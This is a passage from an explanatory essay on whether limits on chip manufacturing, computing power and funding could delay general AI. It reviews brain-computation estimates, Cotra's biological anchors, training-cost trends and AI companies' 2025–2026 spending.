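Companies with smaller sales found it harder to pay for research and a new fab for each generation of chips, and many dropped out. According to a count reproduced in *Slowing Moore's Law*, 20 manufacturers could make chips on the 130-nanometre process of the early 2000s, but only five on the 22- and 20-nanometre processes of about 2012. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, spun off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, which gave up developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel competing to make the most advanced processors.

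The same three manufacturers were still competing in 2026. If the number of manufacturers had kept falling at the rate of the 2000s, only one would have remained by about 2024 and none soon afterwards. The decline is weak evidence that the last company will give up, because when a firm leaves, its customers move their orders to the remaining firms, which can then spread their costs over more chips.

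Having fewer chipmakers makes the supply of chips easier to interrupt. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and all three leading chipmakers depend on ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which Epoch AI lists among the main chokepoints in supply. If ASML stopped delivering, manufacturers could keep running their existing machines until spare parts ran out, but they could not add much capacity for the newest chips.

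The pseudonymous essayist Gwern built an argument about AI on this concentration in *Slowing Moore's Law*, first written in 2012 and updated since. It has four steps:

1. Emulating a human brain takes enormous computing power, somewhere between 1e18 and 1e43 FLOP/s on the estimates that Gwern cites.
2. Reaching that level requires Moore's law to continue.
3. Moore's law depends on mass production in a few very expensive fabs.
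4. Governments can regulate those fabs, or even destroy them, and could therefore delay brain emulation.

An AI written from scratch might need much less computing power than brain emulation, if programmers find methods more efficient than the brain's. Gwern therefore thought slower hardware would make this kind of AI more likely to arrive first.

Gwern's essay is about deliberately slowing Moore's law, and its conclusion would hold even if every fab were making a large profit. Gwern mentions only in passing that Moore's law might end "without any kind of intervention" if new fabs stopped paying for themselves. The essay cites some simple economic models that predicted this would happen between 2015 and 2025. Companies were still building new fabs in 2026, so those models appear to have been wrong.

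Most of the accidental disruptions Gwern cites caused delays. In December 2010, a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba and SanDisk plant cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by an estimated 7.5 percent. The 2011 floods in Thailand hit a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and the storage company Backblaze could not buy drives at the pre-flood price per gigabyte until two years later. Prices fell more slowly after the floods than before, but the industry was also merging into three firms, so the floods may not be the reason.

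### If nobody wants faster chips

Chipmakers might also stop improving their products because customers no longer need better ones. Vinge worked towards this idea in a series of talks. The first, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), described a future called "Legacy Software Forever", in which programmers cannot manage complexity beyond a certain limit and hardware eventually levels off too. He suggested that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, going from a million operations a second to a billion would make software 50 percent more effective, and the next thousandfold increase would add only another third.

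That September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge listed weak demand for hardware among the symptoms of such a future. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gave the fullest account of how it would come about:

1. Ambitious software projects that try to exploit new hardware fail, in more and more spectacular ways.
2. Customers buy fewer advanced chips, because nobody can make proper use of them.
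3. Manufacturers slow their schedules, and Moore's law fails with no physical barrier in sight.
4. Research in materials science stagnates, partly for lack of better computers.

Vinge did not expect this to happen. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

In his scenario, disappointing software causes hardware progress to stall, so the shortage of computing power doesn't cause the initial failure to build general AI. But it could prolong that failure. If a method needs a hundred times more computing power than anyone can buy, its inventors may never find out that it works.

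The economics behind the scenario are sound. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) describe a cycle in which better and cheaper chips attracted new industries to computing, whose purchases paid for the next improvements. Vinge imagined this cycle running in reverse, and something like that began for ordinary processors. As these chips improved more slowly, some users moved to specialised ones, and Thompson and Spanuth warn in the paper's 2021 version that such moves weaken the cycle. In January 2014, while sales of personal computers were falling, Intel halted work on Fab 42, an advanced factory in Arizona, after completing about $1 billion of construction. It resumed the project in 2017.

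Meanwhile, gamers were paying for better GPUs. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming tool that made it much easier to use GPUs for work other than graphics. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Nvidia released a CUDA library for neural networks in 2014, and Google announced its own AI chip, the TPU, in 2016. Gamers had therefore paid to develop the fast parallel chip that AI developers used, and AI developers became its most important customers only later.

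Soon after the release of GPT-4, a writer signing as Brian argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the improvement in AI hardware had come from this reorganisation of chips for AI and very little from Moore's law. He expected the gains to flatten within ten years, because a company can remove the waste of running AI on an unsuitable chip only once. *Defying Moore*, an article in a computing journal, supports his first claim, reporting that specialised 12-nanometre chips can outperform 7- and 5-nanometre ones on deep-learning tasks. But if reorganisation had produced nearly all the improvement, GPUs should have gained a lot of speed per transistor, and the 2021 essay found no clear gain among high-end cards. The essay compared cards on 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the circuits Nvidia added for less precise arithmetic in AI, so the relative contributions of reorganisation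 and Moore's law remain uncertain.

Returns from extra hardware diminished steeply, much as Vinge's logarithmic rule had suggested. OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times as much training computation lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only about 11 percent, according to Asterisk. A thousandfold increase would lower it by about 30 percent. These small reductions in loss made the models much more useful, although Vinge had expected customers to lose interest once returns diminished. GPT-2, from 2019, tended to repeat itself after about a paragraph, while the much larger GPT-3 could reliably stay on its subject.

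Chipmakers have since come to rely on AI developers for much of their growth, so a long run of disappointing models could still set off the sequence that Vinge described. In May 2026, however, the supply of chips had not kept pace with demand, according to CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington.

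## Estimates of the computing power needed, 2008–2020

The hardware-bottleneck argument depends on R, the number of operations that a first general AI requires. Nobody has built one to measure, so most estimates start from the human brain, the only known system that does the same work. Published figures for the brain range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, according to a 2015 survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A stall in chip progress could keep general AI from starting if the requirement is near the top of that range, but would hardly matter if it is near the bottom.

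### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom drew on a 2007 workshop at Oxford to estimate what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a software model that reproduces its inner workings. This approach requires knowing how the brain's parts behave, but not how they produce intelligence. However, the model must include every detail that might matter.

A program that emulates an old computer keeps track of the bits in its memory and ignores the currents in its circuits. If the brain also has a level below which the details can be summarised, the model can stop there. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know where that level was, so they listed eleven and estimated the requirement for eight of them, using

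FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part at each time step × time steps per second.

A spiking neural network represents when each neuron fires and how strong its connections, or synapses, are. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this takes 1e18 FLOP/s, based on 1e15 synapses and a thousand time steps a second. They also list ten operations per synapse, which would make it 1e19. An electrophysiological model divides the neurons into 1e15 compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each, which takes 1e22 FLOP/s. Adding the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals, in ten times as many compartments, takes 1e25. A model of every molecule would need 1e43.

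Most workshop participants thought the right level was one of the first three, from 1e18 to 1e25. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might need more detail. This informal poll is weak evidence, and experiments are far from settling the question. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that the number of neurons researchers can record electrically at one time has risen from a few hundred to several thousand since 2008, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion.

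Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when a $1 million machine would be fast enough. If computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years, as it seemed to for supercomputers, the dates for the three levels were 2019, 2033 and 2044. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, they were 2042, 2068 and 2087. A $1 billion project could start 11 years sooner on the faster trend and 19 years sooner on the slower one. All these dates assume that progress continues, but the report cites a prediction from a 2004 study that heat would limit supercomputers to between 1e18 and 1e21 FLOP/s. Under that limit, only the spiking network could run at full speed.

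Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted estimates of the brain's computing power into hourly prices. In 2015 a dollar bought about 1e13 FLOP/s for an hour. Moravec's estimate therefore came to $3 an hour, and the 1e16 FLOP/s proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil came to $1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace thought prices were falling tenfold about every four years. At that rate, the three levels would begin to compete on price with a person paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055, respectively.

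Those dates are for the human-cost threshold. A buyer who wanted to run just one such system could have afforded the cheapest of the three in 2015, since $100,000 an hour is about $880 million a year. At $1 billion an hour, a year would have cost nearly $9 trillion. Grace also disagreed with Moravec's view that human-like machines would make economic sense only at about $1,000 each, because a computer that does $50 worth of work an hour for three years should be worth around $1 million.

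### Computation inside neurons

Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, argued that estimates like Kurzweil's leave out most of what a neuron does. Neurons receive signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and experiments in 2013 had shown that dendrites produce important electrical spikes of their own, before any signal reaches the cell body. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles an entire convolutional network, the type of neural network then used to recognise images. His formula was

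86 billion neurons × 200 firings a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time steps) = 1.1e21 FLOP/s.

He considered this a lower bound because it omits learning, gene regulation and most of the cell's chemistry. The fastest computer of 2013 reached 5.8e14 FLOP/s on the benchmark he thought closest to practical work, nearly two million times less than this bound. He judged a singularity unlikely in this century.

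Steven Byrnes, who was then new to neuroscience, replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies numbers it should add. It pairs every synapse on a neuron with all 250 dendrite branches, although each synapse sits on only one. A program could process the synapses on each branch and then combine the results, which takes about 10,000 plus 250 steps instead of 10,000 times 250. The formula also pairs each of the last five moments at a synapse with each of the last five at a branch, but a program could keep an updated record of the neuron's state instead. Most synapses are also idle at any given moment. Byrnes calculated that these corrections lower the total about 50,000-fold. That would leave 2e16 FLOP/s, but he meant the calculation as an argument against 1e21, not as his own estimate.

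These corrections do not cover the processes that Dettmers left out. On those processes, Byrnes answered that the builder of an AI needs the brain's useful algorithms but not the biological machinery that carries them out.

Dettmers had anticipated this kind of reply. He called it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns, and he argued that evolution must have heavily optimised an organ that needs so much food to run. He accepted that aeroplanes fly without copying birds in every detail, but said nobody knows which details of the brain an AI can omit. He also complained that the promise of better algorithms can never be disproved.

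The point about evolution is weaker than it looks because evolution optimised a brain made of living cells for the energy available from food. A design that saves calories may not be the one that needs the fewest operations on a chip. Dettmers is right that nobody can disprove the existence of better algorithms, but this is a problem for his own side, because anyone who claims that a shortage of computing power rules out general AI has to show that no such algorithm exists.

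Five years later Dettmers went further and wrote that general AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He expected the size of atoms, the removal of heat and the speed of light to stop progress after about two more orders of magnitude. Adding more chips would not help for long, because they would spend too much time communicating. But he defined general AI strictly, as a system that makes no silly mistakes. For a system that only had to solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with another forecaster's arrival dates. That looser standard is closer to being able to do most intellectual work.

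### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons:

1. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second.
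3. A model needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.
4. The total is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought this range would also cover the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, and probably learning. He expected other kinds of signalling to add little, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise. Much of his disagreement with Dettmers comes from the firing rates they assumed. Using Carlsmith's rate in Dettmers's formula, without any of Byrnes's corrections, lowers the result to between 5e17 and 5e18.

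A second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith found that Moravec's retina figure gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain, depending on the scaling method. But that figure covers only detecting edges and movement, and the retina does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling them up gives 1e16 to 1e20. A similar comparison between image-recognition networks and the visual cortex gives 1e13 to 3e17, though Carlsmith called some of the inputs "very made-up".

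The other two methods are less direct. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. The requirement could still be higher, since the brain may not compute the way chips do. The last method compares how fast information travels inside brains and computers. AI Impacts used it to estimate roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, while a looser comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested 1e14 or less.

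Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 1e21 was required at less than 10 percent. A philosopher by training, he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also cited a 2020 study of a deep network that imitates a single neuron, and its results could imply about 1e21 for the whole brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later used a range of 1e20 to 1e21.

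Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compared the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks will make a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. Brain estimates can therefore show that a given amount of hardware is enough, but the bottleneck argument requires evidence that anything less would fail.

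### The price of one machine

The hypothetical chips from the earlier examples cost $30,000 each and achieve 4e14 FLOP/s in practice. The table gives the cost of running one system at human speed on these chips, with the purchase price spread over four years and electricity excluded.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips | Purchase price | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, central figure | 1e15 | 2.5 | $75,000 | $2 |
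| Carlsmith, top of the signal-counting range | 1e17 | 250 | $7.5 million | $210 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 1e18 | 2,500 | $75 million | $2,100 |
| Dettmers | 1.1e21 | 2.7 million | $81 billion | $2.3 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 1e22 | 25 million | $750 billion | $21 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with chemistry | 1e25 | 25 billion | $750 trillion | $21 billion |

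At Carlsmith's central figure, the hardware is cheap enough to compete with almost any worker. At 1e25 FLOP/s, it costs several times the world's annual output. At Dettmers's figure, which falls between the two, a single machine would cost $81 billion. A rich government could pay that, so price alone would not put the starting threshold out of reach, although Dettmers would reply that millions of chips could not work together efficiently. The machine would still be far too expensive to meet the human-cost threshold.

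The table includes only the cost of arithmetic, and memory could cost more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes of storage. At the 2023 prices given by Asterisk, that much ordinary memory costs $24 million, but high-bandwidth memory costs $960 million, about thirteen times as much as the processors. A simple program would need high-bandwidth memory because it has to read all the data a thousand times a second. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

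### From running to training

Someone also has to create the system that the machine runs. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture, but its training took 1e19, a billion times as much. His colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built on his work to estimate training. Her subject was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six hypotheses, or anchors, each of which ties the training requirement to something in biology:

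- The lifetime anchor equates training with what a brain computes while growing up, which Epoch AI describes as the years from birth to 32. That is a billion seconds at about 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e24 FLOP. Cotra also allowed for man-made systems being less efficient than biological ones, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives her median as 1e27.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain, which developers train much as they train existing models. The medians run from about 1e31 to 1e38.
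- The genome anchor assumes that the model has only about as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes. Its median is about 1e33.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, for a total above 1e40. It leaves out the cost of simulating the world in which those animals lived.

She also kept 10 percent of the probability for the possibility that all six were too low.

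For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation needed to run the model for one second of its experience. She set it at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thought existing designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3e14. The number of training examples is K × P^α, where K and α come from evidence on how much training data models of different sizes need. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience are needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

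The estimate depends heavily on the horizon length. If a model needs 1e14 examples (an invented number), training takes 1e30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, 9e34 with a horizon of a day and 3e37 with a horizon of a year. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought short horizons would be enough for customer service or routine programming, but that a transformative system might need abilities that evolution had shaped over whole generations.

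Training is therefore a much greater obstacle than running the model. Running a model that needs 1e16 FLOP/s would take 25 of the hypothetical chips, worth $750,000. Training it with 1e31 FLOP in 100 days would take $87 trillion worth of the same chips.

### Turning the anchors into a date

Cotra expected cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods to close this gap. If each year a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation, developers spent twice as much, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of 1.3, the gap would shrink by a factor of about 3.6 a year. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so an anchor at 1e33 FLOP required 10 billion times as much. At that rate, developers would reach it in about 18 years. Cotra's model combined all the anchors and limited how far methods could improve, and its central date was in the 2050s.

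*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She had expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI's data put the figure at 10.7. At that rate, growth of ten orders of magnitude takes less than ten years. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices. Her main mistake was to assume that the efficiency of methods would improve by about 30 percent a year, when it actually tripled each year. She had relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. With Epoch AI's figures, a later version of her model by Tom Davidson gives 2030 instead of 2043. This forecast still depends on her uncertain estimate of the computation required.

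Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method. In his view, the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to what a system of a different design would need. Deep Blue illustrates why the comparison may reveal little, since it beat Kasparov with a brute-force search that no human player could carry out. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers could build an aeroplane by 1920 but not in 1900.

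The retrospective defends Cotra, arguing that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that progress still followed measurable trends in computation. It also argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But it concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect general AI sooner than the 2050s. His objection weakens the bottleneck argument at least as much as it weakens Cotra's forecast, because if the brain is a poor guide to how much computing power general AI needs, a large estimate of the brain's computing power cannot show that general AI is out of reach.

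The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Cotra for a different reason, arguing that her model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The retrospective replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that hers was still useful for calculating a date. But the bottleneck argument is about whether that assumption holds. Suppose chips stopped improving at the level of the invented ones, while better methods still cut the computing requirement a hundredfold, about as much as Cotra allowed for the shortest horizon. The shortest-horizon anchor would fall from 1e31 to 1e29 FLOP, the size of the $870 billion run in the earlier example. With the same saving, the longest horizon would still require 1e36 FLOP, ten million times as much.

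## Whether anyone would pay for training, 2018–2026

Cotra's forecast relied on developers spending more on training every year. One version of the hardware-bottleneck argument holds that they will soon be unable to, even if chips keep improving. The cost of the largest training run changes each year by

growth of cost = growth of training computation ÷ growth of price-performance.

If each year developers use ten times as much computation and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, the cost of a training run rises about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a $10 million run would grow to $20 billion in just under four years, and would cost as much as the annual output of the United States in less than eight.

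### A doubling every 3.4 months

This version of the argument became popular in 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an OpenAI analysis usually known as "AI and Compute" and now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They estimated how much computation was used to train well-known AI systems. They counted a network's operations when its developer had described it in enough detail. Otherwise they used the standard estimate from chips and training time, usually assuming a utilisation of a third. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the two methods agree to within about 7 percent, at roughly 5e17 FLOP.

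The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, growing about 11.5-fold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

Better chips explain only a little of the growth in training compute. Moving neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs had sped them up about 35-fold by 2012, and after that developers mostly bought more machines. By 2019, training a leading image classifier took about 1,000 of Google's TPUs six days. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought the limit was far off. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Companies also used most of their AI chips for inference and could move some to training.

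In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could pay for training compute that doubled every 3.5 months, the doubling time OpenAI first published.

1. AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preparatory runs.
2. Computation per dollar was rising tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. A company might spend up to $20 billion on one run, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the share that Carey attributes to the Manhattan Project.
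4. Companies would therefore reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6.

If a new kind of hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years, which is how Carey arrived at an outer limit of ten years. In his second step, he mistakenly treats 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, as the number of tenfold increases in a year. Correcting this makes the limits three to six months earlier.

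In Carey's analysis, whether companies could afford general AI depended on how much computation a brain performs. At 1e18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, 18 years of human life takes about 5.7e26 FLOP, and the trend would pass that figure before companies ran out of money. At 1e25 FLOP/s, the highest estimate he considered, companies would run out of money first.

### The price of accuracy

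Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) how much computation a given improvement in performance takes. Large neural networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises with the square of the number of examples. Statistical error falls, at best, with the square root of that number. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the computation, so computation rises with at least the fourth power of performance.

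In practice, computation rose faster. Among published results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, it grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 512 times as much computation. The estimate is loose, with a 95 percent confidence interval from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, and computation explained only 43 percent of the variation in performance.

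Thompson and colleagues projected that lowering the best error rate from 11.5 percent to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion. Getting to 1 percent would cost 1e20 dollars, around a million times the world's annual output. They concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets without much more efficient methods. But the $100 billion figure appears to come from a second estimate, based on the hardware used, in which computation grew with about the 14th power of the factor by which the error rate fell. If it grew with the ninth power, the same improvement would take 1,800 times the computation instead of 100,000 times, and would cost about $2 billion, which a large company could pay.

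Developers may pay for greater accuracy even when it is very expensive. Language models are worse value by this measure than image classifiers. OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the computation lowers their loss by 11 percent, which implies that computation grows with about the 20th power of performance. Developers still kept paying because the models became much more useful.

### A training run as large as the US economy

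Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a CSET report with the same name as OpenAI's analysis, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated the cost from Google's chip rental prices. At those prices, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million with perfect utilisation, and more plausibly $4.6 million. The trend implied a model costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. Within a few more years, the projected cost exceeded that of some of the most expensive projects in history.

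| Cost of the largest training run equals | Amount | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | One year's output | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would hardly have delayed the last date. It moved to November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Errors in the benchmarks also make little difference. The report puts Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, but by Carey's figures all of NASA's spending was only 0.55 percent in 1966. Using the lower share makes the Apollo date about seven months earlier.

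Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already, and growth to "slow rather than end abruptly". Developers also had trouble coordinating thousands of chips, and there were not enough chips to buy. They advised governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power. But the CSET report estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million to train, so its own figures left room for much larger models.

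### Where the trend broke

The trend had ended well before the CSET report came out. An early check, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Growth then resumed, but more slowly than before 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that this computation has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

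Over eight years, growing 11.5 times a year instead of five leads to about 800 times as much compute. The real shortfall is larger because of the pause after 2018. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 used about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is some 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total, whereas the old trend would have led to more than 100 million times that total. Developers rarely publish these figures now, so there may have been larger runs.

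Lohn and Musser were therefore right about the slowdown, but no one had reached the limit of what they could pay. Training runs in the years when growth stalled cost around $5 million to $10 million, no more than a two-thousandth of Carey's limit for a company. Developers may have lacked the software to use more chips at once, or a reason to think that a much larger model would repay its cost. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* had pointed out that OpenAI's data could be bad news for AI progress, because if computation had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought.

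In 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life. The hypothetical chips from the earlier examples give a similar result. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 of them, which would cost $4.3 billion to buy, and 100 days of training would use up about $300 million of their value. By either measure, the largest known run is still below Carey's $20 billion limit for a company.

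Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a cost of $300 million in 2025 would reach $20 billion in late 2028, $200 billion in 2030 and the present size of the US economy in 2034. This trend is also unsustainable, but it is slower than the one Lohn and Musser projected and allows about eight more years. Training with 5e26 FLOP already comes close to Carey's median estimate of the computation a human brain does in 18 years.

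### Who is paying

Companies are buying far more chips than any one training run needs. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $370 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, up 84 percent from a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion. The 2026 total would be more than three times what Carey thought the US government might pay for a single run.

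Most of this money goes to things other than training the leading models, including buildings, ordinary cloud services and the chips used to answer users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Developers' own spending has grown even faster. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and its spending has been tripling every year. Anthropic's has been quadrupling. At those rates, OpenAI would spend about $4 trillion in 2030 and Anthropic would spend $10 trillion,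 a third of current US GDP. Neither company can keep growing this fast until 2030.

The revenue figures are less certain. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both reports are right, each company now takes in more than it spends on computing, though each also has staff and other costs. That would be a rapid change for Anthropic. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, cites an "optimistic" company projection from December 2025 that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation that year, on revenue of $4.5 billion.

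### Customers or investors

These revenues suggest that customers are willing to pay for AI. Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a rough estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, grows about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can serve grows three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) says total spending is rising even though each computation is getting cheaper, because people use so many more of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

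The same article says that the largest developers' plans would cost far more than their current profits, and perhaps more than they can raise on their own. They therefore depend on the large technology companies and on investors, and both have less cash to spare than a year ago. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. After the results, the four big spenders lost nearly $900 billion in market value.

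They are borrowing to cover the gap. Those four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash coming in.

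Some of the investors are also suppliers. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which make AI chips. Google and Microsoft, which sell computing power, agreed to be anchor investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing, planned for November 2026, according to the German stock-news article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. A supplier that helps finance its customers can keep its sales growing for a while even if the final users pay too little, so strong chip sales are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. Revenue from businesses and individuals who use the models is better evidence, but the figures for the two leading developers come largely from anonymous reports.

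This revenue is still small compared with the construction plans. If the two reports are correct, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year. The capital spending of 2026 alone, spread over four years, comes to more than $180 billion a year. This comparison overstates the gap, because buildings last much longer than four years and many other customers use the same data centres. Amazon's cloud business brought in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39 percent more than a year earlier. Still, revenue has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off, and the companies are committing the money before they know whether it will.

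The large technology companies could cut back without going bankrupt. Seven of them, including the four big spenders, earned a combined $142 billion in the third quarter. Their profits can rise while cash runs short because they pay for a data centre at the start, but accountants spread the cost over its working life. The developers are in a weaker position because a cutback would deprive them of both investment and access to new data centres.

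If investors withdrew, A, the computing power that anyone can attain, would grow more slowly, but the chips already installed would remain. Suppose capital spending fell by 90 percent from its 2026 level, to $74 billion a year. If a single developer could spend all of that on the invented chips, a 100-day training run would still reach about 8.5e27 FLOP, 17 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A government could also replace private investors. Epoch AI calculates that if the United States spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on NASA at the peak of Apollo, about $244 billion a year, three years of spending could support a training run of about 1.2e29 FLOP.

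How a collapse in investment would affect general AI depends on R. If 5e26 FLOP is enough, developers have already paid for it. If R is 1e29 FLOP, as in the earlier example of an $870 billion run, the chips would cost somewhat more than the four companies' entire capital spending for 2026, so losing investors could delay a first general AI by years. Cotra's shortest-horizon anchor would cost $87 trillion, which is more than investors could pay even if the current boom continued.

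## The case against affordable general AI by 2043, published in 2023

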